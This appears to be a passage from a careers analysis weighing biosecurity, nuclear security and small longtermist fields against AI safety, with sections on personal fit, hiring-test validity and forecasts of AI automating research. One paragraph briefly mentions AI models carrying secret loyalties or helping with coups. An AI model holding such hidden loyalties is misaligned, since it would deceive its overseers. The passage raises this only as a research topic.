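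One of Bakerlee's ten proposed projects, for example, is to develop tested instructions that would let an untrained household turn a bedroom into a clean room with fans, filters and tape. People might have to live in such rooms for months if a lethal microbe persisted outdoors. Colleagues' rough tests with tape and towels cut the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold. The target is a thousandfold cut in particles for at least a week. Reaching it will take a lot of work on seals and airflow, but very little biology.

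Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours how many people were working full-time on several such projects in August 2025.

| Project | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Designing, making and distributing reusable masks | About 3 |
| Supplying glycol vapour, which kills microbes in the air | 0 |
| Improvised air filters | 0 |
| An early-warning system for new pathogens | 10 to 12 |

He wanted specialists in manufacturing, logistics and product design for the masks, and hands-on engineers for the air-cleaning work. About half his team had no biology background. He said candidates often asked who would take a job if they declined it, and that often there was nobody else he thought could do it.

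Snyder-Beattie was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but he could also fund the work, which makes his claim more credible. Bradshaw's 2021 article gave less evidence. A commenter noted that it supported its proposed technologies with links but offered little to show that engineers were scarce. Specialists also disagree about priorities. One anonymous expert in 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* would direct young people to risk-prediction models and global monitoring.

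### Why an engineer may still find no job

An engineering student who took this advice seriously found few openings. *Is biosecurity oversaturated* describes the student's search, in which many engineering posts were senior and every LinkedIn listing the student saw had at least 300 applicants per place. The student guessed that at least 50 of those applicants were qualified. Little evidence supports that guess, and one person's search is a small sample, but nobody seems to have published a survey of biosecurity employers that could correct it.

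Bradshaw and Snyder-Beattie compared the number of engineers with the amount of work they thought somebody should do, while the student compared the number of applicants with the number of advertised jobs. If nobody works on glycol supply, probably no employer is advertising for a glycol engineer. The first person to do the work has to persuade a funder to pay for it, and perhaps start an organisation.

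More recent advice puts founders ahead of any scientific discipline. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* says biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders, managers and operations staff than AI safety does. Many of biosecurity's best ideas are ready to expand, which means manufacturing equipment, winning government contracts and delivering goods to many cities. Healthcare is also slow and heavily regulated, so someone who can shorten a six-month delay by several weeks is very useful. An engineer who wants a well-defined job with an experienced supervisor may therefore struggle to find one, even if Bradshaw was right about what the field lacks.

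In a count for 2025, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity posts, of which at least 144 were open to people with less than five years' experience. The people hired may have had more experience than the advertisements asked for. Some training programmes also have demanding entry requirements. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, for example, has required a graduate degree, a place on a doctoral programme or at least three years of relevant work.

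Uncertain funding has also limited some hiring. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds early-warning systems, had to turn away software engineers who wanted to join because it was unsure of its funding and strategy. It later opened two software jobs that required no biology background.

New fellowships should increase the number of applicants quickly. The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship planned a first cohort of at least 20 people in 2026. If all 20 stayed and the estimate of 30 existing workers is right, one cohort would enlarge that part of the field by two-thirds. A field-builder who has helped launch several mentored research programmes writes in *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* that the field's main constraint is people, but that a lack of mentors limits the programmes most. Biosecurity could easily end up where AI safety is now, with plenty of capable juniors and too few mentors.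 Fellows who intend to run projects themselves would add less to the demand for mentors.

### Biosecurity against AI safety

Abbey Chaver, who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving, argues in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* that biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety. Chaver suggests that organisers in places with many biologists and physical engineers, such as Boston, Berlin and Brussels, could do especially well by focusing on it.

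Whether one more person should choose biosecurity depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a biological catastrophe threatens human survival within our lifetimes at 1 to 3%. If the true figure is 2% and the risk from AI is 30%, AI is 15 times as important. But about seven times as many people work on AI safety, so under the logarithmic rule biosecurity would have to be about twice as tractable to be the better choice. If the risk from AI is 10%, biosecurity is the better choice even if the two are equally tractable.

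Snyder-Beattie thinks biosecurity is much more tractable than AI risk, because it has a concrete plan and people can measure whether a mask or a filter works. That seems right for the equipment but is less clear for the whole plan, which depends on distributing tens of millions of masks during a disaster and on people wearing them properly for months. 80,000 Hours still ranks biological risks below AI, partly because it thinks they are less likely to end civilisation for good. Its current review recommends biosecurity to people with a comparative advantage in it, such as a background in biology, physical engineering or entrepreneurship.

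### Nuclear security after MacArthur

Biosecurity has a large funder looking for people, but nuclear security has been short of funding rather than people since the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, decided to leave the field. MacArthur had supported work on international security since 1984, and by its own estimate it supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for independent groups working on nuclear issues.

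The MacArthur Foundation announced in early 2021 that it would end its nuclear programme. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that a strategy review had found the programme would not reach its ambitious goals in the time allowed. The foundation set aside $30 million for closing grants between 2021 and 2023, and its *Nuclear Challenges* records that it made the last of them in 2022. Some of the money helped core organisations survive while they looked for other donors. The grants were also meant to bring a more diverse group of people into the field, although MacArthur was withdrawing money that could have employed them.

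How much funding the field lost is uncertain. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, estimated that annual funding fell by $20 million, to $30 million. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because newer funders such as Longview Philanthropy had begun to give. The two could both be roughly right, since Todd described the loss of a major donor and Toma described the gap left after others stepped in. Toma added that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field had already been badly underfunded.

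*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that quotes a database of foundation grants, gives annual totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. Most of that fall came before MacArthur announced its exit. Large multi-year grants can make annual totals fluctuate, so the 2018 figure may have been unusually high.

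Even the smaller estimate matters to someone looking for work. If a post costs $150,000 a year with overheads, $5 million pays for about 33 people and $20 million for about 133. Todd warned that people with decades of experience would be unable to find jobs. There is no published count of how many left, but a newcomer would have been competing with some of them for fewer posts, and one more good applicant would not have created another post.

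A donor is in a much better position. A gift of $150,000 would add 0.5% to the field's $30 million annual budget and could keep one experienced person at work. That is about 40 times the percentage increase the same gift would make to AI safety's grants for 2026. Someone who can raise money from new donors may be even more useful.

Governments pay for most arms control and nuclear safety, so the fall in philanthropy doesn't mean that nuclear philanthropy is now a bargain. If governments spend $1 billion a year on relevant work (an invented figure), a fall in philanthropy from $50 million to $30 million cuts the total by only about 2%. Independent groups matter if they do things governments won't, such as criticising official policy or keeping unofficial talks going between hostile countries.

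MacArthur's review is another reason for caution, because a well-informed funder concluded that its own strategy wasn't working. But that strategy focused on reducing stocks of the uranium and plutonium used in weapons, and the outside evaluators said they were not assessing the wider nuclear field. The strategy's failure is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of nuclear work.

80,000 Hours still listed nuclear security among its top career paths in June 2026. That is reasonable for people who can get government jobs, which don't depend on foundation funding. A graduate who hopes to work at an independent research group should first find out who would pay the salary.

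### The 2020 list

In 2020, 80,000 Hours tried to find good careers it had overlooked. It asked six advisers which paths more people in effective altruism should explore, and which career ideas people undervalued. An idea was a strong candidate if two advisers suggested it, it looked promising for the long-term future, and it didn't already belong to a priority path. Staff then briefly looked into each candidate. 80,000 Hours already recommended becoming a specialist on China, so the new list proposed specializing in Russia or India.

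The table compares the 14 ideas with the paths that 80,000 Hours listed in June 2026.

| Idea in 2020 | Closest path in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI hardware | AI hardware |
| Information security | AI security |
| Journalism | Journalism |
| Becoming a public intellectual | Public thought leadership |
| Managing research, or assisting someone very productive | Research management |
| Starting a nonprofit | Founding new organisations |
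| Meeting a need in the effective altruism community | Effective altruism field-building |
| Policy outside AI and biosecurity | Diplomacy, congressional staffing and nuclear security, in part |
| History of large social trends | None |
| Expertise on Russia or India | None |
| Formal verification (proving that software meets its specification) | None |
| Non-technical jobs at AI companies | None |
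| Running a very long-term philanthropic fund | None |
| Exploring a new problem | None |

Seven of the ideas became recommended paths, and an eighth did so in part. Information security ranked highest of these, reaching fourth by September 2025. It was missing from the priority paths in 2020 mainly because 80,000 Hours hadn't spent much time on it.

80,000 Hours wrote both lists, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The ideas dropped from the second list aren't necessarily bad. An AI safety researcher objected in 2020 that formal verification mostly catches mistakes in carrying out a design, while the main danger from AI lies in the design itself. But a Coefficient Giving grant later led to Theorem, which does formal verification.

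History is one promising subject that offers few jobs. Open Philanthropy had commissioned its own studies of past philanthropy because it could find little research that met its needs. But most historians depend on universities, which have far too few posts, and 80,000 Hours warned that the career path did not have room for many people. One reader suggested a doctorate in economics instead, since an economic historian can study the same questions and has more alternative career options.

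Another reader proposed specialising in a country that might become much more powerful over the next few decades, such as Indonesia. Foreign ministries already have many Russia experts, so an early Indonesia specialist could have unusual influence once demand for that expertise grew. But the same reader noted that if few people think Indonesia matters yet, few will pay anyone to study it.

### Fields with a handful of workers

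In 2026, about ten people worked full-time on preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria. These would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made any, but Snyder-Beattie thinks there is more than a 10% chance that releasing them would be catastrophic. Bakerlee thinks a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on the subject in their own country within months.

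Three other subjects attract longtermists for similar reasons. 80,000 Hours included two of them, space governance and the risk of lasting totalitarian rule, in a companion list of problems it published in 2020.

Space governance concerns who may use and settle space, and under what rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming territory there but leaves much unclear about private companies and resources. Almost all the resources a long-lived civilisation could use lie beyond Earth, so whoever sets the rules could affect a very large future. The main objection to working on this now is that a treaty written decades before anyone can break it may not bind the people who eventually can, although rapid progress in AI would shorten the wait.

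Researchers on the moral status of AI systems study whether these systems can have experiences or interests that matter for their own sake. If they can, companies may soon be running enormous numbers of beings that nobody is obliged to treat well. But protecting systems that have no such experiences or interests could make AI harder to control and waste effort that people or animals need. Philosophers and scientists of consciousness do much of this research in universities, and Anthropic has employed staff to study the welfare of its models.

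A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check, which could make it easier to seize power. People can work to prevent this by designing models that won't help with a coup, checking models for secret loyalties, or writing laws on military use of AI. Most of this work is done in AI companies, security teams and policy groups, where colleagues do very similar work for other reasons.

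Nobody seems to have published a careful headcount for any of these three subjects, and any count would depend heavily on who is included. If ten people specialise in a subject and another 30 spend part of their time on related questions, counting only the specialists makes an extra person up to four times as valuable under the logarithmic rule as counting both groups. The rule is also least reliable in fields this small.

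The other measures of scarcity fail too. Surveys of leaders only work where organisations already exist, and counts of job advertisements miss demand where nobody has the money to advertise. In a field of ten people, two job changes can look like a trend. The people who know the field best have also usually chosen it because they think it is important, so they are not ideal judges of whether others are right to avoid it.

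A funder's decision about a specific proposal is better evidence. For example, someone interested in mirror bacteria can ask Coefficient Giving or the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to discuss them, whether either would fund a year of policy work in a particular country. A refusal may only reflect the funder's preferences, but the funder's reasons can show whether the obstacle is the idea, the person or the money. Anyone who explores one of these fields and finds little worth doing can save others the trouble by publishing what they learned.

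## Personal fit and timing

Someone can choose a path that is short of people and still do little good there because they turn out to be bad at the work. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* measures personal fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. The person's impact is then the job's average impact multiplied by their fit.

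Suppose someone would be average in one path but in the top 30% in another, and people in the top 30% produce twice as much as the average. The second path is the better choice even if the first does up to twice as much good on average. Differences in neglect within a field are often smaller than that. In 2025, the logarithmic rule favoured non-technical AI safety work over technical work by 1.2 to one, so someone whose fit for technical work was 25% better had reason to choose it regardless of headcount. Differences in neglect between whole problems can be tenfold or more, and few people's fit differs by that much.

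### Two people and two posts

When people divide jobs among themselves, the person with a comparative advantage in a role is the one who gives up least by taking it. Suppose a small group has one research post and one management post to fill, and Nadia and Tom are the only candidates. The table shows what each would produce in a year.

| | Research post | Management post |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in the job | 5 | 6 |
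| Nadia | 10 (fit 2.0) | 9 (fit 1.5) |
| Tom | 8 (fit 1.6) | 3 (fit 0.5) |

Nadia is a better researcher than Tom, and both her fit and her output are higher in research than in management, but the group produces more if she manages. If she does the research and Tom manages, the group produces 10 + 3 = 13 units. If they swap roles, it produces 9 + 8 = 17, because Nadia produces only one unit less as a manager than as a researcher, while Tom produces five less. Since AI safety has many capable researchers and few research managers, a good researcher who would manage nearly as well may also contribute more by managing.

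The result depends on the number of posts and on what Tom is willing to do. If the group could employ two researchers and do without a manager, both should do research, for a total of 18 units. Nadia should also do research if Tom has already accepted the management post and won't swap.

Working out comparative advantage properly requires knowing how well everyone else would do in every job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* therefore recommends that people first identify the job in which they would do the most good, ignoring everyone else, then adjust if they have evidence about other people. Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt had such evidence in the organisation's early days, when each was deciding whether to run it or earn to give to support it. Todd took the job because he would run it better and Matt could earn more, although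 Todd might have done more good by earning to give if Matt's plans hadn't affected the choice. An applicant who doesn't know the other candidates can ask what the hiring manager would do if the applicant declined the job.

### How well anyone can predict fit

For about a century, psychologists have studied how well employers' tests predict job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares an influential set of estimates from 1998 with its own lower ones. Each figure is a correlation with job performance, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column uses the revised figures to give the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow bell curves.

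| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The older figures were too high because of a statistical correction. When an employer hires people by their scores on a test, their scores vary less than the applicants' did, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. Researchers therefore scaled the correlations up. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen by other means, so the correction was too large for those studies. Combining several tests raises the average correlation to 0.47, but that still picks the better of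 two applicants only about two-thirds of the time.

The result for experience weakens the case for existential-risk employers requiring several years of it. However, it comes from comparing people who have done a job for different lengths of time, so it doesn't show that someone who has never managed anyone would do as well as an experienced manager.

Open Philanthropy tested fit unusually thoroughly when it recruited research analysts in 2018. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a CV screen, three paid work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial for 12 people. Open Philanthropy hired four people after the trial, and a fifth without a trial because their work tests were so good. Staff had usually needed two months to judge fit, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could do it in much less than four to six weeks, even with what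 they had learned.

Part of the difficulty came from the job itself. Open Philanthropy had done little of the work before, so it had no finished examples to show people, and one of its tests may have rewarded familiarity with particular ideas. Fit should be easier to judge in a job with a clear product. Applicants' own judgement of their fit isn't reliable either. Muehlhauser thought that three of the five people hired might well not have applied without encouragement from staff.

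80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends starting with the quickest tests of fit: a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the job, then a project lasting one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree. For research jobs like Open Philanthropy's, even the project may be too short to show whether someone is suited to the work. Applying for jobs is another quick test, though an offer is much more informative than a rejection when employers turn most people away.

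### Two hires later or one now

The 2018 survey of effective altruism leaders also asked how urgently they needed people. Each leader thought of a recent good hire and gave the number of years, X, at which they would be indifferent between that person arriving when they did and two equally able people arriving X years later. The median of 24 answers was two years. If the value of a hire falls by a constant yearly rate r, then

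(1 + r)² = 2, so r = √2 − 1 ≈ 41%

At that rate, a hire four years from now is worth a quarter of the same hire today. The tenth percentile answer was that a hire's value halves in six years, which implies a discount rate of 12% a year. Three leaders answered six months, which implies 300%. The same leaders discounted future donations at a median of only 16% a year.

80,000 Hours called the rates for hires "astonishingly high" and warned readers not to base career changes on them. The question was confusing, and some leaders gave the second person little value because their organisation didn't need two people with the same skills, even though the question allowed that person to work elsewhere. A leader who counted the second person at half value was comparing one hire now with 1.5 later, so an answer of two years implies a rate of 22%. Some high answers may have been sincere, for instance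 if a project would have failed without the hire or if the hire could soon manage others, but an urgent need at one organisation isn't a reason for everyone to hurry.

### Building career capital or acting soon

People can become more productive while they wait, so even a high discount rate doesn't settle whether to start now. At 41% a year, four years of training breaks even if a year of work afterwards achieves four times as much. Ngo's guess of a tenfold gain, in *The career and the community*, would justify waiting more than six years. The post also raised the worry that other people may have filled the jobs by then.

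In the 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues, Todd said that which career capital to build depends on how sure people are about what will matter in 20 years. People who are sure can specialise, for example by studying machine learning, while others can build skills that are useful for many problems, as civil servants and journalists do. People who need both should generally start with transferable skills, since they can still specialise later. This makes sense when priorities change slowly, but it uses up years that may be unusually valuable if AI is about to transform the field.

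### How fast AI is taking over research

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks and has reached 27 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

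A four-year doctorate takes roughly 8,000 hours. Models would reach tasks of that length in about two and a half years if the recent pace continued, or in nearly five at the older pace. This extrapolation is crude because software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks but can't check most doctoral research. METR also timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the times for the rest.

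*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to research judgement. On eight open-ended AI research problems, models designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results while using experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores have shown no such acceleration, so the apparent speed of progress depends on the measure.

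TasteVal gave the models their research problems, and models are still worse at choosing problems than at working on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that asks which of two AI safety proposals is better. Experienced researchers agreed with its answers an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A beginner therefore has more reason to practise choosing questions than running experiments,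 which fits employers' expectation that AI will take over junior technical work first. Nobody knows whether people will still be better at choosing questions by the time a beginner could finish a doctorate.

Forecasts of full automation differ by decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts self-improving AI less than a year away. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects automation sooner than before, but thinks a lack of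 computing power for experiments could still slow progress afterwards.

At the other end, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median year for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. Some of the gap arises because that milestone is broader than automating AI research.

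### A doctorate or an early start

Suppose someone who starts work now produces 1 unit a year for four years and, having learned on the job, 1.5 a year after that. If they do a doctorate instead, they produce 0.2 a year while studying and 3 a year afterwards. AI takes over their work after five years on a short forecast and after 25 on a long one. The table shows their total output with no discounting and with each of the two median discount rates from the 2018 survey.

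| Yearly discount rate | Short: start now | Short: doctorate | Long: start now | Long: doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 35.5 | 63.8 |
| 16% | 4.1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| 41% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

Without discounting, the doctorate pays off if the work lasts a little over six years. At a discount rate of 16%, starting now is better for someone unsure which of the two forecasts is right if they give the short one more than about a 64% chance. At 41%, starting now is better even on the long forecast, as it is at any rate above around 30%. The choice can therefore depend on a survey figure that 80,000 Hours told people not to trust.

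The better choice also depends on how much the doctorate teaches. If it raised later output to 2 units a year instead of 3, starting now would be better on the long forecast at 16% too. Neither choice is final. A student can leave after a year if AI advances quickly, having lost 0.8 units of work, and someone who starts now can apply for a doctorate later.

### Comparing three offers

Leah, an engineer who has managed a small team, has offers to be a junior AI safety researcher, a research manager, or an engineer improving air filters for pandemics. The engineering job needs a year of fundraising before the work can start. Her yearly contribution in each job is its average value multiplied by her fit and by the share of her output that would be lost if she declined. All the numbers are invented.

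| | Researcher | Research manager | Biosecurity engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value a year | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Leah's fit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Share lost if she declines | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Her contribution a year | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Total if AI takes over in 4 years | 7.2 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Total if AI takes over in 20 years | 36 | 67 | 80 |

The research job has the highest average value but comes last on both forecasts. It would be the best choice only if Leah's fit were about 1.7 on the short forecast, or 2 on the long one. She could be wrong about her fit by that much, but she is unlikely to learn this from an interview, so she would need to try the work for several weeks.

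The choice between the other two jobs is much closer. They are equally good if AI takes over in exactly five years, and management is better if it happens sooner. On the long forecast, management is also better if 42% of Leah's output would be lost without her, rather than 35%. Leah can't find out when AI will take over, but she can ask the employer how good the next candidate is and ask funders whether they would pay for the filter work immediately. Without the year of fundraising, the engineering job would come first on both forecasts.
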